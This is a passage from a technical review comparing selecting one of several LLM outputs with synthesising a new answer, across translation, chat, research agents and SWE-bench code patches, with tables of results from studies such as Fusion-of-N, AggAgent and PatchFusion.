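Khairi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere presented their method, Fusion-of-N, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It needs no training. The synthesiser is usually Command A, a Cohere model with 111 billion parameters. It receives the candidates in random order, compares their strengths and weaknesses in writing, then writes an answer that combines the best parts. In early trials, the researchers found that the prompt also had to tell the model to leave out the worst parts. *Thomson*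 uses a shorter prompt that skips the written comparison.

For the translation test, Command A translated each English text five times into each of ten languages. The texts came from WMT24++, a test set with human reference translations. XCOMET-XL, a model trained to grade translations, scored each output against the reference. The oracle returned the candidate with the highest score. Best-of-N used a Cohere reward model that had no access to the reference.

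Synthesis beat best-of-N in every language, by at least 3 points and by 11.4 in Korean. It also beat the oracle in German, Russian and Chinese, but lost to it in the other seven languages. Its lead over the oracle in Chinese was 0.8 points. Khairi and colleagues cite an estimate that the metric agrees with human preferences about 74% of the time when two systems differ by that much.

The three wins are small, but an extra attempt can't explain them. On average, a sixth translation by the same model would score no higher than a randomly chosen one of the first five, and so lower than the best of them. The oracle also chose by the same metric used for grading, so any quirk in the metric worked in its favour. Command A therefore gained from either the candidates or the written comparison. Separating the two would require a control in which the model reasons just as long before translating but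 sees no candidates.

The large margins over best-of-N are weaker evidence for synthesis. In German, for example, synthesis beat best-of-N by 5.0 points but beat the oracle by less, so a better selector could have closed most of the gap. The reward model was probably poor at judging translations.

### Chat and the size of the synthesiser

Open-ended chat has no reference answers, so it has no perfect verifier. Khairi and colleagues instead used GPT-4o to judge answers to 498 difficult prompts in 11 languages against answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. With five candidates from Command A, synthesis had an average win rate 3.8 points higher than best-of-N. The gain was 9.6 points in English and 9.5 in German, but best-of-N did better in Chinese (by 3.5 points) and Arabic (by 1.0). In German and Spanish, the synthesised answers beat Gemini's more than half the time.

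The average gain was larger, about 8 points, when the candidates came from Aya Expanse, an 8-billion-parameter model. Some of this gain may come from Command A's stronger writing, because this much larger model was still the synthesiser, while best-of-N could only return what the small model had written. Khairi and colleagues found that 84% to 92% of the characters in the synthesised answers matched text in the candidates. Command A seems to have kept most of the small model's wording, although this method also counts short, common phrases as matches.

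Synthesis raised the win rate against Gemini by about 6 points with two candidates, while best-of-N needed four for a similar gain. Both methods levelled off after about seven candidates.

Synthesis also needs a more capable model than selection does. Khairi and colleagues tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters both as synthesisers and as raters that scored each candidate from 1 to 5. The smaller models were more useful as raters. Synthesis improved steadily with size and gained another 5.5 points between the 27B model and Command A. With Command A, synthesis was clearly better than rating. Command A belongs to a different family, so size may not be the only cause, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that small models gain little from synthesis on mathematics.

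### Synthesised answers as training data

The same choice arises when developers train a model on answers from several teacher models. Khairi and colleagues collected one answer per prompt from each of five teachers: Command A, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemma 3 27B. They then trained one copy of a student model on the answers a reward model chose, and another on answers Command A synthesised from all five.

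| Student | Test | Trained on selected answers | Trained on synthesised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111B | Chat, win rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 46.3% |
| 111B | Translation, XCOMET-XL score | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| 111B | Geography questions in five languages | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| 111B | Grade-school mathematics in 11 languages | 90.5% | 89.2% |
| 7B | Chat, win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.8% | 17.1% |
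| 7B | Translation, XCOMET-XL score | 75.6 | 76.4 |

The larger student improved on everything except mathematics when it learned from synthesised answers. The smaller one improved only on translation.

These gains seem to depend on having different teachers. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, synthesis from all five teachers won 65.4% of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and selection won 61.0%. When all five candidates came from DeepSeek-V3, synthesis won 59.0% and selection won 58.9%. The researchers sampled at a low temperature here, so the five DeepSeek answers may have been too alike for synthesis to add anything.

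For the geography questions, the paper also reports how well the synthesising model does alone, which most of these experiments don't. Command A alone answered 40.5% of the training questions correctly, the lowest score of the five teachers. When it read all five teachers' answers, including its own, it scored 58.6%. The best single teacher scored 48.9% and best-of-N scored 49.8%. The candidates clearly helped, as they did in Kim's experiment when they came from stronger models. But the paper gives no oracle score for these questions. If the teachers' errors were independent, at least one teacher would be right on about 94% of them. Shared errors would lower that figure, but probably not to 58.6%.

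### Mathematics again favours selection

Khairi and colleagues also tried Fusion-of-N on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school mathematics problems in several languages. Best-of-N scored higher than synthesis in six of the seven languages they tested, while synthesis led by one problem in German. Across all 1,750 answers, best-of-N got 15 more right than synthesis, and the oracle got 41 more.

The researchers suggest that synthesis may be poorly suited to problems with one right answer, or that the synthesiser would need special training for them. Reward models also judge mathematical answers better than translations, because developers can train them on many problems with known answers. Synthesis therefore faced a stronger selector in mathematics, where it lost, than in translation, where it won.

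### An agent that reads eight attempts

Research agents search the web, read pages and take notes over dozens of steps before they answer. The log of one attempt at a hard search question can exceed 60,000 tokens, so eight such logs do not fit in a 128,000-token context window. A synthesiser that reads only the final answers would miss the evidence behind them.

*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, from Princeton University, gives the synthesiser tools for searching the logs. The system, AggAgent, has four:

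- One retrieves the final answer of one attempt or of all of them.
- One searches a log for keywords and can limit the search to what the agent's tools returned, leaving out the agent's own reasoning.
- One opens up to five consecutive steps of a log in full.
- One submits the finished answer.

AggAgent cannot search the web itself. Its prompt includes a warning against trusting a majority and an instruction to treat a search result as stronger evidence than an agent's conclusion. Reading the logs adds 5.7% to the cost of the eight attempts, compared with 41% for writing a summary of every log first, as some earlier systems do.

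The researchers tested three open models, each of which read its own attempts. BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus contain questions about facts that are hard to find, and BrowseComp-Plus limits the search to a fixed collection of documents. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions, and DeepSearchQA questions require complete lists. HealthBench-Hard and ResearchRubrics require long answers, which an LLM judge marks against a rubric. Each table cell gives the percentage scores for best-of-N, AggAgent and the oracle, in that order. Best-of-N returned the attempt in which the model reported the most confidence.

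| Benchmark | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 51.3 / 56.0 / 58.7 | 58.7 / 62.7 / 67.3 | 70.7 / 71.3 / 73.3 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 68.7 / 71.3 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 74.7 / 79.3 | 76.0 / 77.3 / 78.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 31.0 / 37.4 / 51.0 | 53.5 / 54.2 / 67.1 | 58.1 / 60.0 / 72.3 |
| DeepSearchQA | 35.3 / 49.3 / 64.0 | 57.3 / 66.0 / 76.7 | 64.0 / 65.3 / 82.7 |
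| HealthBench-Hard | 9.9 / 28.0 / 40.9 | 13.0 / 28.1 / 40.7 | 8.8 / 24.5 / 39.0 |
| ResearchRubrics | 37.7 / 45.3 / 49.8 | 42.4 / 49.4 / 51.0 | 39.0 / 45.4 / 49.7 |

AggAgent scored above best-of-N and below the oracle in all 18 comparisons. Its largest leads over best-of-N, of 15 to 18 points, were on HealthBench-Hard. There the models' confidence was almost unrelated to answer quality, so best-of-N did little better than a random choice. *Compute as Teacher* also found that synthesis significantly outscored deployable selectors on HealthBench.

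Synthesis's losses to the oracle on long answers are more surprising, because long answers should give it the most to combine. On HealthBench-Hard, a single GLM attempt averaged 8.7%, the better of two 21.3% and the best of eight 40.9%. This steep rise implies that scores for the same question vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points if they are roughly normal. Some of that variation reflects real differences in answer quality, but some must come from inconsistent grading by the LLM judge, and the oracle benefits from both. Grading the oracle's chosen answers a second time would show how much of its 13-point lead over AggAgent remains.

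With only two attempts, luck has less effect, and synthesis did better relative to the oracle. On HealthBench-Hard, synthesis scored 24.5% with GLM against the oracle's 21.3%, and 25.0% with Qwen against 24.5%, but 19.3% with MiniMax against 21.1%. Going from two attempts to eight raised GLM's synthesis score by only about 3.5 points but its oracle score by almost 20.

Most of GLM's improvement, from 8.7% to 24.5%, came with the first synthesis of two attempts. Rewriting a single attempt under the same instructions might have achieved part of it. AggAgent's prompt for long answers requires a response at least as comprehensive as the best attempt, which probably helps on a rubric that rewards coverage. The simpler synthesiser, which saw only the final answers, used a prompt from earlier work and scored 10.5% with two attempts, so the gap between the two synthesisers may come partly from the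 prompt and not from access to the logs.

### Choosing an attempt or writing a new answer

In this study, selection came close to synthesis on search questions but did much worse on long answers. The selector was a version of AggAgent with the same tools, but it had to return one attempt's answer unchanged.

The oracle scores fit poorly with the researchers' explanation that good material is scattered across the attempts. On both long-answer benchmarks, the best single attempt scored higher than the synthesis for all three models. By the benchmarks' grading, each set usually contained a report better than the merged one, but the selector failed to find it. Synthesis avoids having to pick one winner, which may be its main practical advantage when whole reports are hard to judge.

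In DeepSearchQA, each answer is a list, which counts as correct only if it is complete and contains nothing wrong. A synthesiser could in principle combine several partial lists into a complete one and so succeed where every attempt failed. The oracle still led AggAgent by 11 to 17 points.

### A stronger reader

One result in the AggAgent study does exceed the oracle with eight attempts. When the stronger MiniMax-M2.5 read GLM-4.7-Flash's attempts on BrowseComp-Plus and synthesised an answer, it scored 72.7%, against the oracle's 72.0%.

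| Benchmark | GLM reads GLM's attempts | MiniMax reads GLM's attempts | Oracle over GLM's attempts | MiniMax, one attempt of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 56.0% | 55.3% | 58.7% | 50.2% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 71.3% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 64.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.4% | 38.1% | 51.0% | 45.7% |
| DeepSearchQA | 49.3% | 52.7% | 64.0% | 54.4% |
| HealthBench-Hard | 28.0% | 26.7% | 40.9% | 9.7% |
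| ResearchRubrics | 45.3% | 46.1% | 49.8% | 40.0% |

The test had 150 questions, so the scores correspond to 109 correct answers for MiniMax and 108 for the oracle. MiniMax must have correctly answered at least one of the 42 questions that GLM failed in all eight attempts, but a one-question lead could easily disappear in another run.

The cause of the recovery is also unclear. MiniMax averaged only 64.2% when it worked alone, so GLM's attempts must account for much of the 72.7%. But the margin over the oracle depends only on the 42 questions that GLM never solved. With eight attempts of its own, MiniMax solved 118 of the 150 questions at least once, including at least ten of those 42. However, it had no search tool when it read GLM's logs. It may have found evidence there that GLM had misread, or it may have recalled the answer. A control in which MiniMax attempted the 42 questions from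 scratch would help to decide, but the study does not report one.

Elsewhere the stronger reader, MiniMax, made little difference. It averaged 48.6% over the six benchmarks when it read GLM's attempts, compared with 47.9% when GLM read its own. MiniMax reached 57.3% when it read eight attempts of its own, so the quality of the attempts mattered far more than the quality of the reader. On Humanity's Last Exam, MiniMax did worse with GLM's attempts (38.1%) than in a single attempt with web search (45.7%).

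### How often correct answers come from wrong attempts

The appendix to the AggAgent study gives examples of the system building a correct answer from attempts that were all wrong, but does not count how often this happened. Another table in the appendix gives an indirect estimate. It lists the questions that MiniMax's AggAgent got wrong even though at least one attempt was right, with three on BrowseComp, two on BrowseComp-Plus and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam.

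Those numbers equal the gaps between AggAgent and the oracle. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the oracle was right on 112 of 155 questions and AggAgent on 93, a difference of 19. If AggAgent had recovered a right answer from a set of candidates that were all wrong, the gap would have been smaller than the number of losses. So if the lists are complete, MiniMax never did so on these three benchmarks. For DeepSearchQA, the table gives 45 cases, which would imply 19 recoveries, but three of the four percentages fit a total of 26, which equals the gap.

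The same table shows why AggAgent lost correct answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, it found the decisive evidence but misread or ignored it in 68% of the losses, and never retrieved the relevant part of a log in only 11%. Better search tools would therefore help less than better judgement of the evidence.

### A commercial system

OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models through one interface, released a synthesis service called Fusion on 12 June 2026, according to Data Science Dojo's *OpenRouter Fusion API*. Several models research a question separately. A judge model then lists where their answers agree, where they contradict each other and what they miss, and another model call uses that analysis to write the final answer.

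In *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, Thomas reports the company's own evaluation on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks, each with about 39 weighted criteria. Some criteria have negative weights, so a merged report loses marks if it repeats a candidate's errors.

| Models that researched the question | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, alone | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5, alone | 60.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, alone | 65.3% |
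| Opus 4.8, two runs | 65.5% |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6% |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 69.0% |

Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer in all four combinations. The two rows with Fable 5 cover only 93 tasks because its content filters blocked the other seven.

Merging two runs of Opus raised its score by 6.7 points, which Thomas takes as a sign that much of the benefit comes from synthesis itself. The gain could also come from extra searches. Two runs can make twice as many searches as one, and Thomas suggests elsewhere in the report that Opus would have scored higher with a larger search budget. A single run with double the budget would have been a fairer baseline.

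The evaluation reports neither a best-of-N score nor the score of the better Opus run on each task, so it can't show whether synthesis beat selection. The AggAgent figures give a rough idea of what a perfect selector might have gained. Taking the better of two attempts added 4 to 5 points to the average score on ResearchRubrics and 11 to 13 on HealthBench-Hard. Fusion's gain of 6.7 points falls between those two ranges.

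The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) reported results on the same tasks, with the same judge model, two weeks before the launch. Between those results in May and the launch in June, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score alone rose from 40.6% to 60.3%, and Kimi K2.6's rose from 27.3% to 53.7%. Both models were in a cheap three-model panel with Gemini 3 Flash. The panel's merged answers beat its best member by 21.8 points in May and by 4.4 in June, even though a stronger model wrote the merged answers in June. The gain from merging shrank mainly because the individual models scored higher.

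Adding a model did not always help either. In the May test, a panel of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 66.0%, and 65.9% with the weaker Gemini 3.1 Pro added. Scores rose by 2.4 points on academic questions and fell by 2.7 on general knowledge.

While preparing the tests, OpenRouter found that the models' web searches were returning DRACO's grading rubric, and it blocked the pages containing the rubric before producing the published scores. Any benchmark with public rubrics carries this risk when the models can search the web, and a panel has more chances than a single model to find them.

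### When a simple merge does as well

A synthesiser may also do worse than a rule that needs no language model. In *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Shamay (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 pick out the important items from one office worker's meetings, emails and chats. The model processed each batch five times, and Shamay combined the five lists in several ways. The simplest was the set union, which keeps every item that appears on any list.

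The union had the highest recall. On a scale from 0 to 1, synthesis by the same model scored 0.073 lower than the union and 0.048 lower than best-of-N. It tended to drop correct items that appeared in only one list. The LLM council described earlier similarly lost about half of the rubric items that only one report covered.

Prompting the synthesiser to favour recall removed most of the deficit. It came within 0.002 of the union, which would put it slightly ahead of best-of-N. Recall is a lenient test for the union, as it was for the merged biomedical lists, and the study does not report how many unimportant items each method let through. The data also come from one person's messages, which Shamay labelled alone. Still, when the output is a list and missing an item is the main risk, a synthesiser should have to beat a union, which takes little compute.

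Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied tasks with short answers in *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*. They ran several teams of GPT-4o agents on the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks that require web browsing, files and code. Their system, M1-Parallel, has a model read every team's transcript and give a final answer. With three teams, it solved on average nine more tasks than a single team, at roughly three times the cost. With five teams, it solved 11 more.

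They call their oracle best-of-k and describe it as the upper bound for all their ways of combining answers, but of these methods it strictly limits only majority vote. They also asked for a different plan each time to make the teams' attempts more varied. This worked no better than repeating the same request, probably because some of the new plans included unnecessary steps just to be different.

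## Results on code checked by tests

On software bugs, the best selectors come within a few percentage points of a perfect selector, while a model that rewrites the candidates in a single reply does much worse. Merging failed patches occasionally produces one that works. So far, though, systems that merge patches have fixed at most as many bugs this way as they have failed to fix despite having a correct candidate.

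### Why code suits this comparison

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A model receives an issue's description and the project's code, and writes a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. The patch counts as correct if it passes two sets of hidden tests (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second passes on the original code and should still pass afterwards, which catches patches that break something else.

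Researchers can run these tests on a merged patch as easily as on the candidates, so they can score both and know exactly what an oracle would have achieved. Because a patch consists of separate edits, they can often trace each edit in a working merged patch to the candidates that contained it. This is much harder with a line of mathematical reasoning.

### A working patch from six failures

*A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchFusion, which merges patches by fixed rules without calling a language model or running tests. The paper's main example is a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django has a command that opens a database's own command-line program, which should inherit the user's environment variables. These hold settings such as where to find other programs. When Django had no variables of its own to add, it passed on an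 empty list, so the database program started with no environment variables.

The fix needed edits in two places. The PostgreSQL-specific code had to return Python's "None" instead of an empty list, and the shared code that launches the program had to pass on "None", which means "inherit everything".

One bug required two edits to fix. Six coding systems each submitted a patch, but three patches made only the first edit and three made only the second. All six patches failed the tests, so no selector could have fixed the bug. PatchFusion combined the two edits, dropped extras such as added comments, and produced a patch that passed.

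PatchFusion contains no language model, so it cannot have fixed the Django bug from scratch. This case is therefore clearer evidence of recombination than the examples from mathematics. It also involves a real bug, unlike the sums Farmanfarmaian constructed to test for recombination.

### Which edits PatchFusion keeps

PatchFusion works in four steps:

1. It merges identical patches and counts how many candidates submitted each one.
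2. It groups patches that change the same files and use similar names for functions and variables, then takes the group with the strongest overall agreement.
3. It chooses one patch from that group.
4. It splits all the patches into small edits, each of which replaces one stretch of the original code, and tries to rebuild the chosen patch from edits that at least two candidates share.

To replace the chosen patch, a rebuilt patch that changes a single function or class must be shorter and have more support among the candidates. A rebuilt patch can also combine edits from up to three places, as in the Django case, but it must stay short and at least two candidates must have made each edit. If the rebuilt patch doesn't meet these conditions, PatchFusion returns the chosen patch unchanged.

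Step 4 uses the rule that worked best on the list of Switzerland's neighbours. The rule again does poorly when only one candidate has a correct edit or when several candidates share a mistake. *EGSS* (2026), a study of software agents, warns of "consensus errors", in which several attempts arrive at the same plausible but wrong fix.

### How close PatchFusion came to the oracle

Yang and colleagues took the SWE-bench Verified patches from six systems on the public leaderboard. For SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers languages such as Java, Rust and Go, they used patches from seven models. The table shows how many bugs each method fixed.

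| Method | Verified (500 bugs) | Multilingual (300 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate, on average | 388 | 212 |
| Best single system | 396 | 218 |
| Candidate most similar to the others | 403 | 219 |
| PatchFusion without step 4 | 421 | 230 |
| PatchFusion | 426 | 236 |
| Oracle | 443 | 263 |

Most of PatchFusion's advantage comes from choosing a better patch. Rebuilding the patch in step 4 fixed five more bugs on Verified and six more on Multilingual, without losing any existing fixes.

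Across the two benchmarks, eight of PatchFusion's successful patches were not among the candidates. Some of them may fix bugs that a candidate had also fixed, so PatchFusion recovered between one (the Django bug) and eight of the 94 bugs for which every candidate was wrong. If the Django bug was the only recovery on Verified, PatchFusion also failed on 18 bugs there that a candidate had fixed. To beat the oracle, it would then have needed 19 recoveries from the 57 Verified bugs that no candidate fixed.

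PatchFusion fixed 41 Verified bugs that the best single system missed. Other systems had already fixed at least 33 of them, so at most eight are wins over the oracle. The paper's abstract describes the 41 as bugs "that no single source solves", which could be misread as 41 wins over the oracle.

In step 3, PatchFusion chose a failing patch for 55 bugs that some candidate had fixed. For 42 of these, the correct patch was in the same group as the chosen one. The two patches usually changed the same files, and the wrong one often scored higher on measures of agreement.

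Agreement was also less useful when all the candidates came from one model. On Verified, the patches chosen in step 3 fixed 95% of the bugs that the oracle could fix. On Defects4J, a set of Java bugs for which one model had written all ten candidates per bug, the figure was 58%.

### The same model as selector and as writer

Yang and colleagues also gave the candidates to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model, and had it either choose one patch or write its own final patch. It had no test results in either case.

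| Result | Verified | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed by choosing a candidate | 396 | 214 |
| Bugs fixed by writing a patch | 317 | 183 |
| Written patches that could not be applied to the code | 96 | 38 |
| Written patches that only reproduced a candidate | 87 | 144 |
| Failures despite a correct candidate, when writing | 126 of 443 | 80 of 263 |

Writing a new answer fixed 79 fewer bugs than choosing a candidate on Verified and 31 fewer on Multilingual. On both benchmarks, writing fixed no bugs for which every candidate was wrong. On Verified, 443 bugs had a correct candidate, and the model fixed 317 of these and failed on the other 126.

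One cause of the failures was formatting. A patch has to quote the surrounding code exactly, and the model often misquoted it or wrapped the patch in other markup, which a selector can't do. The other cause was writing a new patch when one of the candidates was already correct. This happened in 92 of the 126 failures on Verified and 49 of the 80 on Multilingual. For a bug in the Druid database, for example, the model proposed a plausible check for empty time intervals, which failed the tests.

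Formatting may explain more of the gap than these counts suggest. If the unusable patches had all applied, and had passed the tests at the same rate as the others, writing would have fixed about 392 bugs on Verified and 210 on Multilingual, almost as many as choosing. That estimate is probably generous, since the model may have made more formatting errors on harder bugs. Yang and colleagues conclude that a strong generator can do harm when the pool already contains correct patches. Their experiment supports this for a model that writes out a patch in one reply. An agent that edits the files directly and runs the code would avoid most formatting errors and might do better.

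### Selecting by review and comparison

A carefully designed selector can recover most of what the oracle gains, even when it uses a small model. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, had GPT-5.4 nano write eight patches for each bug in SWE-bench Verified. A committee of further calls to the same model then chose one:

1. Five critics judge whether each patch fixes the issue, and the system drops any patch that no critic accepts.
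2. Comparators judge the remaining patches in pairs. They see each pair in both orders, and a patch wins only if it comes out ahead both times.
3. The system returns the patch with the most wins.

A single attempt fixed 67.0% of the bugs, the committee fixed 76.4% (382 bugs) and the oracle fixed 79.0% (395 bugs). A better selector could therefore have fixed at most 13 more bugs than the committee, since the remaining 105 had no correct patch to select. Doubling the number of patches to 16 let the oracle fix only one more bug, raising its score to 79.2%.

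Those 105 bugs leave far more room for synthesis than for better selection. A synthesiser that matched the committee on the other bugs would beat the oracle if it fixed 14 of the 105. That recovery rate, 13%, is higher than most of the rates measured on mathematics and far above DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate of zero on its own sets of failed patches.

The committee relies on the idea that many weak judgements add up to a strong one. Suppose a comparator prefers the correct patch in a pair with probability $\tfrac12+\sigma$, and its votes are independent. The probability that a majority of $r$ votes fails to favour the correct patch is then at most

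$$e^{-2r\sigma^2}.$$

For a comparator that is right 60% of the time, $\sigma$ is 0.1, and about 230 votes lower this bound to 1%. In practice, repeated votes from one model aren't independent, because the model tends to misjudge the same pair in the same way. Without the critics, three votes per pair gave 76.2% and 15 votes gave 75.9%.

Giving the comparators better information helped more than adding votes. On a pool of patches from Qwen3.6-27B, comparators that saw only the issue and the patches chose patches that fixed 67.0% of the bugs. When they also had access to the project's code, the figure rose to 69.6%, still well below the oracle's 79.2%.

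Other results show how much selection depends on the judge. With patches from Gemma 4 31B, a simpler committee without critics fixed 61.0% of the bugs, while always taking the shortest patch fixed 62.8%. On CommonGen, where a model must write text that includes required concepts, the committee lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%. On Blocksworld, a set of planning puzzles, a simple program can check any plan. Selecting with that program solved 99.0% of the puzzles, the same as the committee, and used about a sixth of the tokens.

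### Turning a verifier's comments into new candidates

A selector usually discards its reasons once it has chosen. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, use those reasons to write more candidates. One model plays every role:

1. It writes five programs for a contest problem.
2. As verifier, it checks each program against a list of requirements, marks each requirement as met, violated or unknown, and picks a winner.
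3. If every program scores poorly, or too many judgements are unknown, it writes three more: a repair of the winner, a repair of the runner-up and a solution that takes a new approach.
4. The system drops new programs that fail the public example tests, and the verifier chooses between the rest and the original winner.

This method combines the two approaches. Each repair rewrites one candidate using the verifier's comments, and the last step selects one of the candidates. Tomihari and Ichikawa tested it on 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench.

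| Result | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by an existing verifier that only selects | 924 | 829 |
| Solved with the new candidates | 938 | 839 |
| Oracle over the original five | 938 | 840 |
| Recoveries from all-wrong sets | 18 of 117 | 7 of 215 |
| Failures despite a correct original candidate | 18 of 938 | 8 of 840 |

With Gemma, the system recovered as many problems as it lost, so it tied with the oracle, and with Qwen it finished one problem behind. These are good results for a method that anyone could deploy, and they depend mostly on high retention. The system kept the right answer on 98% to 99% of the problems that had a correct candidate, compared with about 70% when DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrote patches freely. The tasks differ, but it probably helped that the system keeps the original winner in contention and replaces it only with a program that passes the public tests.

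The recoveries don't show that the verifier's comments were useful. The system wrote three more programs, so an oracle choosing from eight candidates would be a fairer comparison than one choosing from five. The new programs also had an output limit of 8,192 tokens, twice that of the originals, and some problems may have needed a longer answer. A control with three ordinary attempts, the same longer limit and the same public tests would separate the effect of the comments from the effects of the extra attempts and the longer limit.

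Across eight benchmarks and both models, the method beat the selecting verifier in nine of 16 comparisons, tied in four and lost in three. The largest gain, four points, was for Qwen on GPQA Diamond, where eliminating wrong options may have helped.

### Cost and difficulty

*When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) compared selection and rewriting with more equal effort spent on prompts, tuning each method's prompts automatically under the same maximum budget. It tested five open models on 200 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its single attempt. In best-of-N, a model picks one of three attempts. In Debate, two attempts are each revised after an exchange, and a judge model then writes the final answer.

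| Method | Problems solved | Tokens, relative to one call with a reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One call with a reasoning prompt | 61.5% | 1.0 |
| Self-Refine | 66.1% | 2.1 |
| Best-of-N | 65.7% | 3.8 |
| Debate | 63.7% | 3.4 |

The token counts weight output four times as heavily as input, to reflect typical prices. Self-Refine and best-of-N clearly beat the single call, but Debate's lead over it could be chance. Selection (best-of-N) did slightly better than synthesis (Debate), though the comparison isn't exact because best-of-N had three attempts to work with and Debate had two. Self-Refine, which rewrites one attempt, did as well as best-of-N with little more than half the weighted tokens.

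The extra calls did not help more on harder problems. Self-Refine and best-of-N gained 9 to 10 points on the second-hardest quarter of the problems but only about 2 on the hardest, and a statistical test showed no overall trend with difficulty. When a model can't produce a workable approach, its attempts may contain little worth selecting or rewriting.

The choice of model mattered much more. Compared with the single call, best-of-N lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 4 points and raised GLM 4.7 Flash's by 18. A result for one synthesiser or selector may therefore not hold for another.

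Some programming tasks, like Lean proofs, have a verifier that makes oracle selection practical. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared collaborating teams with independent agents on 12 long tasks, including fast code for graphics processors, formal proofs and software exploits. The best result from ten teams of ten agents beat the best result from 100 independent agents on ten of the tasks. It also beat the result from a single team of 100 on all four tasks where such a team was tested. When a verifier is available, collaboration within teams can be combined with selection between them.

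### What passing the tests establishes

A patch that passes the tests behaves as they require on the inputs they use. It may still be incomplete, and a patch that fails may be correct.

OpenAI's engineers examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them (about 82). In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs but the description mentions only one.

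The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark, while all-wrong sets made up 11% of Yang and colleagues' bugs and 21% of Sunkaraneni and colleagues'. Many of those sets may contain a patch that fixes the issue as described and fails only because of the tests. This affects recovery rates because merging could solve such a bug only by matching an unstated requirement, and the oracle has more chances to do that.

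The requirement may also have been in a model's training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. A language model's apparent recovery on this benchmark could therefore come from having memorised the published solution. A fresh-solve control, in which the model attempts the task without the candidates, would help to reveal this because the model could still draw on anything it had memorised.

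OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after its audit of Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of the faults let incomplete fixes pass rather than reject correct ones. Human reviewers found such weak tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, and an automated review found them in 4.1%.

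Even a patch that works may not be good enough to use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. The estimate allows for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. However, the patches came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, and these agents could not respond to feedback as a human contributor would.

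Maintainers' judgements could shift the comparison in favour of either selection or synthesis. PatchFusion removes edits found in only one candidate, which may leave a cleaner patch but could also remove a useful test or comment that doesn't affect the hidden test results. A blind review by maintainers of selected and merged patches for the same bugs would show whether the ranking by tests still holds.

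## Evidence on errors that candidates share

PatchFusion, the rule-based patch merger, kept edits that several candidates shared. That rule works if candidates make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. The damage depends on how many candidates share the mistake.

| Candidates | Oracle selection | Selection by a fallible judge | Majority vote | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
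| All give the same wrong answer | Fails | Fails | Fails | Usually fails, because it has to contradict every candidate |
| Most make the same error but a minority is right | Succeeds | Often fails | Fails | Often fails |
| One is wrong and the rest are right | Succeeds | Usually succeeds | Succeeds | Usually succeeds |

### How often models give the same wrong answer

Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with over 12,000 questions. All 37 were wrong on the same 160 questions, each of which had nine wrong options. Across these questions, the share of models that picked the most popular wrong option ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100%. It would have been about 23% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random.

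Random picking is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. The answer key can also be wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" option, but on six of these the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Near-unanimous errors on a benchmark may therefore reflect flaws in the benchmark more than flaws in the models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* later confirmed the overlap on a larger scale. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Among 349 models on a test with mostly ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from different companies can share errors too. One from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither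 company has announced any connection between them.

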